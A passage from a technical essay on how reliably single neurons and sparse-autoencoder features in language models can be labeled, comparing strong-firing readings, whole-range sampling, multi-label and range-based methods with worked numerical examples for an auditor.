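Here $x$ is the MLP block's input from the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so $g$ acts as a gate. If $g$ is 4, the activation is 11.8 when $u$ is 3 and −11.8 when $u$ is −3. If $g$ is −4, the activation is only about 0.2 in size for either value of $u$.

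With the gate open, the activation is close to

$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

The positive pole therefore responds most to inputs along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$, and the negative pole to inputs along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, these two directions are nearly at right angles, so the neuron is in effect two detectors that push the output in opposite directions. An auditor who ranks inputs by absolute activation may find two unrelated themes and call the neuron polysemantic, while one who looks only at the highest activations will never see the negative pole.

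Cammarata reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron by looking at both of its poles, according to Leiphone's Chinese news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The positive pole responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, flames and the front of a car, and the negative pole responds to round things. On this account, the old synthetic pictures misled people because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the search for the picture that most strongly activated the neuron drifted toward whiskers and fur. Cammarata trusts strong firings but still blames this well-known error partly on a winner-take-all summary.

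### Offshoots and recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows new responses out of old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

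Superposition would also produce neurons with several meanings, but which meanings shared a neuron would be arbitrary, since a network could store the same concepts in many almost equally good ways. Under recursive generalization, each new response resembles an earlier one, so knowing one of a neuron's responses helps you guess the others.

Leiphone describes an experiment meant to separate the two accounts. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons were easy to interpret and covered more, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a network packs unrelated things together when it runs out of room, these neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated things.

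The result counts against the idea that a lack of room is enough to cause superposition. It may be a weak test, though, because Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored extra concepts only when the concepts were rare, and curves appear in almost every photograph.

Linsefors gives theoretical reasons to expect clean MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The MLP blocks also need compression much less than the residual stream does. As empirical evidence, Linsefors notes that a method for splitting a model's MLP weights into working parts found fewer active parts than there are neurons, when one might expect more under heavy superposition.

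A label written from a neuron's strongest firings can still be wrong about its other firings, even though recursive generalization may well explain how neurons acquire their odd responses. If an auditor labels the neuron "iy" and it fires on "do it yourself", the label is wrong about that firing. There is also a risk that people will find a link between any two inputs after the fact. Watching a neuron during training, as Cammarata did, is a good safeguard. Another would be to ask people to link random pairs of inputs and see how often they succeed.

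### How far down to read

Cammarata says the share of neurons with one job depends heavily on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted, but these samples were fairly small.

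The 90% and 97% figures measure different things. A neuron with two related functions isn't an arbitrary mixture, so it fails the first standard but passes the second.

The choice of cutoff can also determine how many jobs a neuron appears to have. The made-up unit from earlier fires at about 9 on 100 weapon requests and at about 4 on 10,000 pieces of chemistry homework. It has one job if the auditor counts only activations above 8, but two if the cutoff is 3, and then nearly all of the firings are homework. Cammarata seems right to be wary of applying one cutoff to every neuron and to treat the overall percentage as a rough guide. But an auditor who reports that a neuron "has one job" still has to state the cutoff.

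Even a low failure rate leaves many neurons unexplained. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons with two poles each, or 917,504 poles. If Cammarata's figures held for this model, between 18,000 and 37,000 poles would have no explanation, and these could include ones an auditor needs.

### How much of the effect the strong firings carry

Cammarata's estimate concerns meaning, but Tigges and colleagues tested whether weak activations matter to the model, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is divided into many small blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%.

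This test ranks neurons against one another on a single token, but finding which of a neuron's own firings matter requires ranking tokens for that neuron. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, one range for each pole. Together, the two results are good evidence that weak activations add little on average.

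But an average can hide concentrated damage. Suppose the loss is 2 per token, so a 2.9% increase adds 0.058. If the increase is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%. If it all falls on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8 and the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 330. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning by putting back what they call double-negative activations, so pruning by strength apparently impaired that reasoning.

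Transcoders also provide evidence for trusting strong firings. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* identified "neuron features", transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. These account for more than half of all feature activations in the late layers of several models, even though transcoders are not trained to match neurons.

In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron. A cutoff on the neuron's activation predicts very well when the feature fires, so the transcoder mostly keeps the neuron's strong firings and drops its weak ones. Neuron features are much less common in early layers, and the case for reading single neurons is weaker there.

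In the image model ResNet-50, by contrast, most of a neuron's effect came from pictures outside its top tenth. The two results may be compatible, since setting a ResNet neuron to zero probably changed something on nearly every picture, whereas an expert neuron may barely activate on most tokens. The models and the measures also differ, so neither result shows what an auditor would find in the other kind of network.

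A neuron's strong tail contains many more tokens than a list of its top examples. In a million tokens, 30,000 lie above the neuron's 97th percentile and another 30,000 lie below its 3rd. A list of the top 20 includes one in 1,500 of the tokens above the 97th percentile and none of those below the 3rd.

These ablation results don't measure coverage or sensitivity, because they don't involve a label. They show only which firings are most important for a label to fit.

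### Predicting a neuron from its description

In a separate test, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and describe it in words. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were correct 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

This is good evidence about coverage, at least for the kinds of firing in the test. If labels often failed to fit those firings, the judge would have missed them. It is much weaker evidence about sensitivity, because few random passages fit a label without making the neuron fire. Suppose a neuron fires only on "Wednesday" but its label is "days of the week". A test uses 100 passages in which the neuron fires and 100 random ones, five of which mention another day. The judge gets 195 of the 200 right, or 97.5%, but if all seven days are equally common, the label's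 sensitivity is only 14%.

A balanced test also makes a label for a rare event look more accurate than it would be in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong on 5% of the passages with strong firings and 5% of those without. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly predict 95 strong firings and wrongly predict 4,995. Almost all the passages returned by a search with this label would be ones where the neuron did not fire strongly.

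The simulation test is more demanding. A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token in passages with high activations, and the researchers put these guesses in place of the real values. This recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored. In symbols, with $L$ for loss,

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

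For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the ceiling restores 0.08 of that, a score of 73% means the description restored about 0.058, or 58% of the damage.

$R$ can fall when the description misses a firing, which leaves damage unrepaired, or when it wrongly predicts one, which can add new damage. $R$ also weights mistakes roughly by how much they affect the model, which plain accuracy does not. The ResNet-50 descriptions did far worse on a similar replacement test, but they had to cover all pictures, while this test used strong firings. A score of 73% on strong firings is impressive, but it doesn't show how well the same descriptions would do on the rest of the range.

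The texts that agents wrote to beat the 10-billion-token corpus show that at least some text matching a neuron's description makes the neuron fire. They don't show what share of matching text does, because only the agents' best attempts had to succeed.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests interpretability by measuring how easily a judge can tell the examples of different units apart. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but did noticeably worse when they came from across the range. A neuron's activations across this wider range often formed several coherent clusters, which fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that some neurons have more than one role.

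The same work includes a case where the strongest firing is no guide. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the neuron that best separated text containing the phrase from other text. These neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the text that made each neuron fire most strongly in a large corpus almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, that text contained the phrase 76% of the time. A neuron can therefore carry useful information about something that never appears near the top of its range.

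### The extreme tail of a concept direction

Work on directions also supports the argument for trusting strong firings. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied directions fitted to known concepts, such as "car" in photographs or "joy" in text. People had marked which tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) belonged to each concept, so the researchers could compare activations on those tokens with activations on the rest.

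Even in the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept had activations above the 98th percentile of the tokens outside it. Many patches of a car, for instance, activated the "car" direction no more than the background did. But most pictures of a concept had at least one patch above that percentile.

The line alone wouldn't make a good detector. If patches were independent, a picture with 100 patches and no car would have an 87% chance of at least one patch crossing it. Goldberg and colleagues therefore chose a cutoff for each concept, called the tokens above it SuperActivators, and predicted that a concept was present wherever one appeared. The table shows F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The first three collections are photographs and the others are text.

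| Collection | Average over all tokens | One vector for the whole input | Asking the model | SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

SuperActivators performed best in every collection. An object may fill only a small part of a picture, so it makes sense that a few strong patches would beat an average over all of them. More surprisingly, lowering the cutoff to include more of the concept's own tokens made detection worse. The best results came from roughly the top 5–10% of those tokens.

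Goldberg and colleagues explain the tail through attention. They consider an attention head that looks for a concept and writes the same concept back. If $s_i$ is the concept's activation on token $i$, the head updates it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each $i$ and are proportional to $e^{\gamma s_i s_j}$. A token that already has a high activation gives more weight to other tokens with high activations, and so gains more.

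Suppose 98 tokens are at 0, one is at 1 and one is at 2, with $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1. After one update, they are at about 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The lower gap has grown by 13% and the upper gap by 57%, so the top token has moved further from the rest. After many updates, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences within the tail shrink. Goldberg and colleagues think real models stop well before that point.

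This is strong evidence that high activations can be the most reliable ones, but it only indirectly supports interpreting an unknown neuron from its top examples. Goldberg and colleagues started with a known concept and labeled data, then looked for where the evidence for it was. An auditor with an unlabeled neuron has to infer the concept from its strongest firings. The detectors were also far from perfect. If a detector's precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.45 means it misses more than half the cases and more than half its alarms are false.

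### Reading a neuron by what it adds to the output

Descriptions like these start from the text that activates a unit. Shone and Dunlap start instead from what a neuron contributes to the model's output. Whatever makes it fire, an MLP neuron pushes the residual stream along its fixed output vector $w$ when its activation is positive and along $-w$ when its activation is negative.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this helps. It pushes the model toward "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have almost nothing in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output has one obvious function. Choi and colleagues' automatic label for when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so an auditor who searched the labels for that name would miss it.

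The neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, because the gate is open only for negative activations. An auditor who read $w$ without checking the activation's sign would get the effect backwards.

Shone and Dunlap turn vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens for reading the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how a small change in one layer's activation would affect what comes later. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the result to translate a layer's vectors into tokens.

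Averaging makes the lens simple, but it can also make it less accurate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Both versions describe a vector's typical effect, which may differ from its effect on an unusual prompt.

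Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Otherwise, an auditor would have to relearn what the outputs mean at every layer.

The 1% figure is probably the best argument against the view that neurons are too tangled to interpret. But it measures what a neuron adds on a single prompt, so it doesn't support the labels given to a neuron's inputs. The "John" neuron's label could have poor coverage even though its output is easy to read. A neuron would also count as unmixed if its two poles promoted different concepts on different prompts. And in a circuit of 200 neurons, a rate of 1% means about two mixed contributions on each prompt.

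Output readings may matter most where input labels conflict. If the made-up unit adds the names of chemicals on both weapon requests and homework, "weapon requests" and "chemistry homework" are both poor labels for it, and "names chemicals" would tell an auditor more. That label still doesn't show when the unit fires, so an auditor who wants to detect weapon requests has to test the unit's firing separately. Shone and Dunlap combine the two kinds of evidence when they look for hidden behavior in fine-tuned models.

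Shone and Dunlap's third finding is about facts, which earlier work had found to be spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an auditor could hope to interpret the whole group. The top neuron alone would give only part of the explanation, even if its label were perfect.

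### A smaller share but a larger number

How many neurons an auditor would have to read depends on the model. inneratom-ai repeated Tigges and colleagues' pruning test on 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without experts) and six with experts. For each model, inneratom-ai looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, that share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs far more of them on each token. The number rises in all four dense families:

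| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one label per second, an auditor would need more than three days to read the labels of 286,000 neurons for a single token. A list of the ten strongest would cover about one in 29,000 of them. An auditor interested in one behavior needs far fewer than 286,000, as the agreement circuit showed, but finding them requires attribution to that behavior rather than a ranking by activation.

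The share in Tigges and colleagues' model also depends on which neurons one counts. Their test left the shared expert, a block that runs on every token, unchanged. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. These shares are still small, so the correction weakens the original result but does not overturn it.

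Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they would in a dense model. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of this apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens. When a simple clustering program grouped the same tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Tigges and colleagues' model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

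Cammarata reports roughly similar results for dense models and models with experts, so the two sides may disagree here. The texts used in the tests could also matter, as testingthewaters argued.

inneratom-ai's title, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, promises more than these numbers can deliver. A large model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and still have one clear job for each of them. The counts are a good argument against expecting a short list of neurons to explain a whole prediction, but they don't test Cammarata's 90%. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study that will.

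### Six neurons that vote for a vowel

The strong neurons together can matter far more than the weak ones even when no single one matters much. Suppose 320 of a layer's 4,096 neurons have an activation of 1 on some token, and the other 3,776 have 0.03. The strong neurons hold 99% of the squared length of the activation vector, so ignoring the weak ones loses very little. But each strong neuron holds only 0.3%, so a summary that reports just the top neuron leaves out almost all of the activation.

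Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a real group of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 10 million prompts, they picked the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores, then looked for neurons that were often picked together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

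They measured damage with the KL divergence, which compares the original probabilities $p$ for the next token with the probabilities $q$ after an ablation:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The measure is zero if nothing has changed. On random prompts ending in "an", switching off all six neurons gave a median of 4.99, which is a very large change. In one example, the model's first choice after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Shilov and colleagues then did the reverse, keeping the six neurons and four others that are active on a great many prompts, and switching off the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. The median was only 0.053.

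Yet switching off any one of the six does almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues describe them as casting redundant votes. A toy calculation shows how this can happen even if no backup neurons compensate for the missing one. Suppose the model's score for vowel words minus its score for other words starts at −4, and each of the six neurons adds 2.

| Neurons switched off | Margin | Probability of a vowel word |
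|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | −4 | 2% |

The first ablation lowers the probability by about 0.2 percentage points and the fourth by 38 points, although every neuron contributes the same amount. An auditor who ablated only the top neuron would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered, and would make the same mistake about the other five.

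Ranking neurons by attribution can also mislead an auditor of this model. Shilov and colleagues had to set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were among the top contributors on more than 20% of prompts. An auditor who reported the biggest contributor on each prompt would often name one of these neurons, whatever the prompt was about.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of other groups of neurons, for tasks such as closing parentheses, copying a name from earlier in the text and multiplying numbers. They count a prompt as partly explained if a group passes two tests. Switching the group off must substantially change the prediction, and keeping it on must preserve the prediction when most other neurons in at least one of the group's layers are off. With groups of up to 128 neurons, 10.3% of new prompts passed, or 3.3% when the group had to explain at least twelve layers. The search may have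 missed many groups, and the other prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons.

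## Describing the whole activation range

An auditor can avoid choosing a cutoff in advance by describing a unit across its whole activation range. Several methods do this, at least in part. The made-up unit from earlier is a good test of them. It fires 100 times at about 9 on weapon requests (concept A) and 10,000 times at about 4 on chemistry homework (concept B), so its top 20 examples are all weapon requests. A better method should reveal B, ideally without losing A.

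### Sampling weaker firings

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of choosing the excerpts a language model uses to label a feature. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded when each of an SAE's 131,000 features fired. For each of more than 500 features, they showed 40 short excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed.

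Some labels came from a feature's top examples, some from a random sample of its firings, and others from a quantile sample. For the quantile sample, the researchers ranked the firings by strength, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and took excerpts from each group.

They then tested each label on 100 excerpts in which the feature fired, ten from each group, and 100 in which it didn't. They used two main scores:

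- **Detection:** a model reads the label and five excerpts at a time, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in each excerpt.
- **Fuzzing:** the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the label fits the marked tokens.

Both scores are the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. They can differ sharply for the same label. One feature's label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The model could recognize a marked "is" as a linking verb, but almost any text contains a linking verb, so the label didn't help it predict which excerpts would activate the feature.

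The table shows the median scores.

| Source of the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random firings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Quantile sample | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The gain from broader sampling is real but small. Showing the model 40 excerpts instead of 10 made about as much difference.

Labels from top examples were better at ruling out excerpts in which the feature didn't fire, but they missed more of its weaker firings. In other words, they were more specific and had lower coverage. (Paulo and colleagues' word for coverage is "sensitivity".)

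The averages also hide large differences in both directions for individual features. For one feature, the label based on the top examples described buffers that separate or protect things. The label based on the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

For another feature, the top examples produced a label about food that scored 0.89 on both tests. The label produced from the whole range, about words near prepositions and articles, scored only 0.57 and 0.54. Since the tests covered all ten groups, the food label must have fitted most of the weaker activations too. The broader sample therefore contained the right pattern, but the labeling model did not identify it.

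### Equal numbers or equal widths

Random and quantile sampling would both reveal concept B in the made-up unit, but they would probably miss concept A, the weapon requests. A random sample of 40 firings contains no weapon request 67% of the time. A quantile sample contains none 66% of the time, because it takes only four firings from the top group, where 100 of the 1,010 firings are weapon requests.

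An auditor who wants to see both concepts should instead divide the range into intervals of equal width. Taking five firings from each of eight intervals between 0 and 11.5 would give about 14 weapon requests and 26 pieces of homework. Delisle and Tan use a simpler mixture of up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the firings. For this unit, that would give about ten weapon requests and 20 pieces of homework.

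The choice of test excerpts matters just as much. The label "weapon requests" scored almost 1 on the 2023 simulation test, which favored top excerpts. It would score about 0.5 on Paulo and colleagues' detection test, because only about one of the 100 firings is a weapon request. "Chemistry homework" would score about 0.99 on the detection test, although it leaves out the unit's strongest response.

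To catch overly broad labels, Delisle and Tan add excerpts in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires. For the "don't stop" neuron, these might include other uses of "stop".

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a feature's label predicts how strongly the feature activates, as well as whether it activates at all. A model uses the label to predict which activation quantile each document came from, with an extra group for documents in which the feature is inactive. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual groups. A label that fits strong and weak activations equally well can't get a perfect score, because it doesn't distinguish them.

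*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) still labels each feature from at most ten top examples, and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) from at most five.

### Several labels for one unit

When a sample contains unrelated concepts, a single short label has to be vague or leave something out. PRISM, a method from Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, gives each unit five labels instead:

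1. Average the unit's activation over each excerpt of 512 tokens, and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly between the 99th and 100th percentiles.
2. Convert the excerpts into embeddings and sort them into five clusters of similar text.
3. Show a language model the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster, and have it write a label for that cluster.

PRISM therefore reads much further down than a list of top examples, but still covers only the top 1% of excerpts.

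To measure polysemanticity, Kopf and colleagues convert the five labels into embeddings and average the cosine similarity between every pair. A low average means the labels describe different things. Seven people also wrote labels for eight units and rated how similar their own labels were. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's scores, for instance 0.40 against 0.38 for one neuron, though eight units is a small sample.

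One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL appeared on OpenAI's list of possibly monosemantic neurons, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The neuron may really be polysemantic. However, PRISM clusters whole excerpts rather than the tokens on which the neuron fires, so a neuron that responds to "a" in several kinds of text could also get several unrelated labels.

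### Whether five labels beat one

Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with single-label methods by having a model write ten texts for each label, then running these and 1,000 random texts through the network. Their main score, AUC, is the chance that the unit's average activation is higher on a text written for the label than on a random one. The table shows the average scores for 60 GPT-2 XL neurons.

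| Labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's label from 2023 | 0.64 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 |
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 |
| PRISM with only one cluster and one label | 0.75 |
| Best of five labels borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 |

The 0.85 that Kopf and colleagues emphasize is the score of the best of five labels, picked after seeing their scores. Labels borrowed from other neurons reach 0.65 when picked the same way, slightly more than GPT-4's single label. The fairest comparison uses one label from each method, and PRISM scores 0.75 to GPT-4's 0.64. This suggests that PRISM's sampling and prompts help, although with so few neurons the uncertainty ranges overlap.

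The advantage also depends on the units. For SAE features in Gemma Scope, PRISM's best label averaged 0.54, while an existing single-label method that also considers a feature's effect on the output reached 0.58.

AUC isn't a very demanding score either. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by making the concepts too narrow or too broad. Only five scores reliably got worse, and PRISM's two scores were not among them. The five were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap score used for image neurons, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

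Kopf and colleagues also wrote labels from other parts of the range. The best of five labels had an AUC of 0.85 when the excerpts came from the top quarter, but only 0.69 to 0.74 when they came from the lower three quarters, not far above the borrowed labels. This gap is weaker evidence for trusting strong firings than it appears, because a correct description of texts with low activations should produce low activations, and AUC counts that as a failure.

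In the made-up example, PRISM would reveal B, but whether it would reveal A depends on how the firings are spread over the excerpts. The 10 million tokens make about 19,500 excerpts, so the top 1% is about 195. If no excerpt contains more than one firing, the top 1% would include all or nearly all of the 100 weapon requests and about 95 pieces of homework, and clustering would probably separate them. But an excerpt with three homework tokens at 4 has a higher average than an excerpt with one weapon token at 9, so if the homework tokens always came in threes, no weapon request would reach the top 1%.

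*NeuronScope* also writes several labels, but it gets them by splitting a long draft label into separate conditions and grouping them. It finds roughly 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. The draft comes from the highest activations, so it would probably mention only weapon requests.

### A range for each concept

NeuronLens, from Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, starts with known concepts. The researchers took texts that already had class labels, such as news stories about sports or business, and recorded each neuron's activations on every class. The activations for a single class usually followed something close to a bell curve, so NeuronLens assigns the class the range

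$$[\,\mu - \tau\sigma,\; \mu + \tau\sigma\,]$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation on that class, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\tau$ sets the width. Haider and colleagues use $\tau = 2.5$, which covers about 98.8% of a bell curve. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state near the end of the network, like those in the BERT study, and not MLP neurons.

In the made-up unit, A has an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so its range is 6.5 to 11.5. B has an average of 4 and the same standard deviation, so its range is 1.5 to 6.5. The two ranges meet without overlapping, but B is a hundred times more common, so about 62 homework tokens still fall in A's range, alongside 99 weapon tokens. An auditor who treated every activation in A's range as a weapon request would be wrong 39% of the time.

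The range also becomes useless if a class doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose we add the 300 differently worded weapon requests on which the unit stays at zero. The average for A falls to 2.25 and the standard deviation rises to 3.9, so A's range runs from −7.6 to 12.1 and includes almost everything. The wide range is at least a sign of the missed requests, which no sample of firings could give the auditor.

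### Evidence from NeuronLens

Haider and colleagues first checked how many neurons matter to more than one class. They ranked GPT-2's neurons by average absolute activation on positive and negative film reviews from IMDB, and took the top 30% for each. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%. They count the shared neurons as polysemantic, but a neuron with a large activation on all text would also appear in both sets without representing either kind of review.

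Neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B is an example of how meaning might change along the range. Among science and technology stories, texts near its average activation are about chips and processors. Texts near the upper end also cover business topics, such as subscription plans and the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and texts near the lower end mention marathons and elections. The language model that identified these themes was given each text's part of the range, so a blind comparison would be more convincing.

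Haider and colleagues' causal test is stronger evidence. They tried to make models fail on one class without affecting others by setting the most active neurons for that class to zero, either always or only when a neuron's activation was in the class's range. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles in 14 classes.

| Model and method | Loss on the target class | Loss on other classes |
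|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, always zero | 81.0 | 15.4 |
| GPT-2, zero only in range | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, always zero | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, zero only in range | 98.6 | 66.3 |

The claim that ranges reduce side effects by up to 25 percentage points comes from the Llama result. That reduction is large, but the method is hardly precise when the other classes still drop by 66 points. The GPT-2 result is better, since almost all the side effects disappear while the target class drops nearly as much as it does without ranges.

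Overlapping ranges probably explain part of the remaining damage. When the researchers compared pairs of emotions neuron by neuron in Llama, the activations overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of cases and by less than 25% in 4%. Overlap was greatest in the neurons that were least active for a class, so an auditor can't expect ranges to separate classes in an arbitrary neuron.

### Probabilities instead of a fixed range

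A fixed range treats an activation at its edge the same as one at its center. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead calculate how likely each concept is, given the activation $x$. By Bayes' formula,

$$P(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c_i)\,P(c_i)}{\sum_m p(x \mid c_m)\,P(c_m)}$$

where $p(x \mid c_i)$ is how often concept $c_i$ produces an activation near $x$, and $P(c_i)$ is how common the concept is. They assume that all concepts are equally common, so the $P(c_i)$ terms cancel.

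The method suppresses a concept by multiplying the activation $x$ by $1 - P(c_i \mid x)$, as long as $x$ is within 2.5 standard deviations of that concept's average. In the made-up unit, an activation of 6.5 is equally likely to be A or B, so suppressing A halves it to 3.25. An activation of 8 is 99.9% likely to be A, so suppressing A reduces it to almost zero.

Assuming equal frequencies is reasonable for suppressing a concept, but an auditor who wants to know what caused a firing should use the real frequencies. The probability of A then drops from 50% to 1% at an activation of 6.5, and from 99.9% to 95% at 8. The two concepts are now equally likely at about 7.4.

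Fereidouni and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, using both hidden-state coordinates and SAE features. In all 25 comparisons, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, less than four other methods did. For hidden-state coordinates on news stories, perplexity rose by 0.39, compared with 1.03 for fixed ranges and 16.9 for setting the neurons to zero.

This is partly because it often removes less of the concept. In a task about parts of speech, accuracy on the target class fell by 28 points, compared with 70 for fixed ranges. But accuracy on the other classes fell by only 5 points, compared with 55, which is a much better result if the auditor mainly wants to avoid side effects.

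They also measured how well activations for different concepts separate, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. On the five datasets, average separation ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for hidden-state coordinates and from 0.45 to 0.71 for features of the best SAE. Suppression was more precise where separation was higher. Better units and better descriptions of their range therefore seem to work well together.

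An auditor who had not thought of chemistry homework would not discover concept B from either the fixed ranges or the probabilities. The probabilities add up to 100% over the concepts on the list. If the list contained only weapon requests and sports news, and the unit never fired on sports, a homework token with an activation of 7 would almost certainly be a weapon request according to the probabilities. The fixed ranges would give a useful hint, because about 98% of the unit's firings would lie outside A's range, but the auditor would still have to read some of those firings to learn what they were.

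### What the methods cost

To compare the published costs, the table applies them to the job of writing one description for each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The dollar figures are for Llama 3.1 70B at the prices that Paulo and colleagues used.

| Step | Cost per unit | Cost for all the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One label from 40 excerpts | $0.0002 | $92 |
| Detection score | $0.006 | $2,700 |
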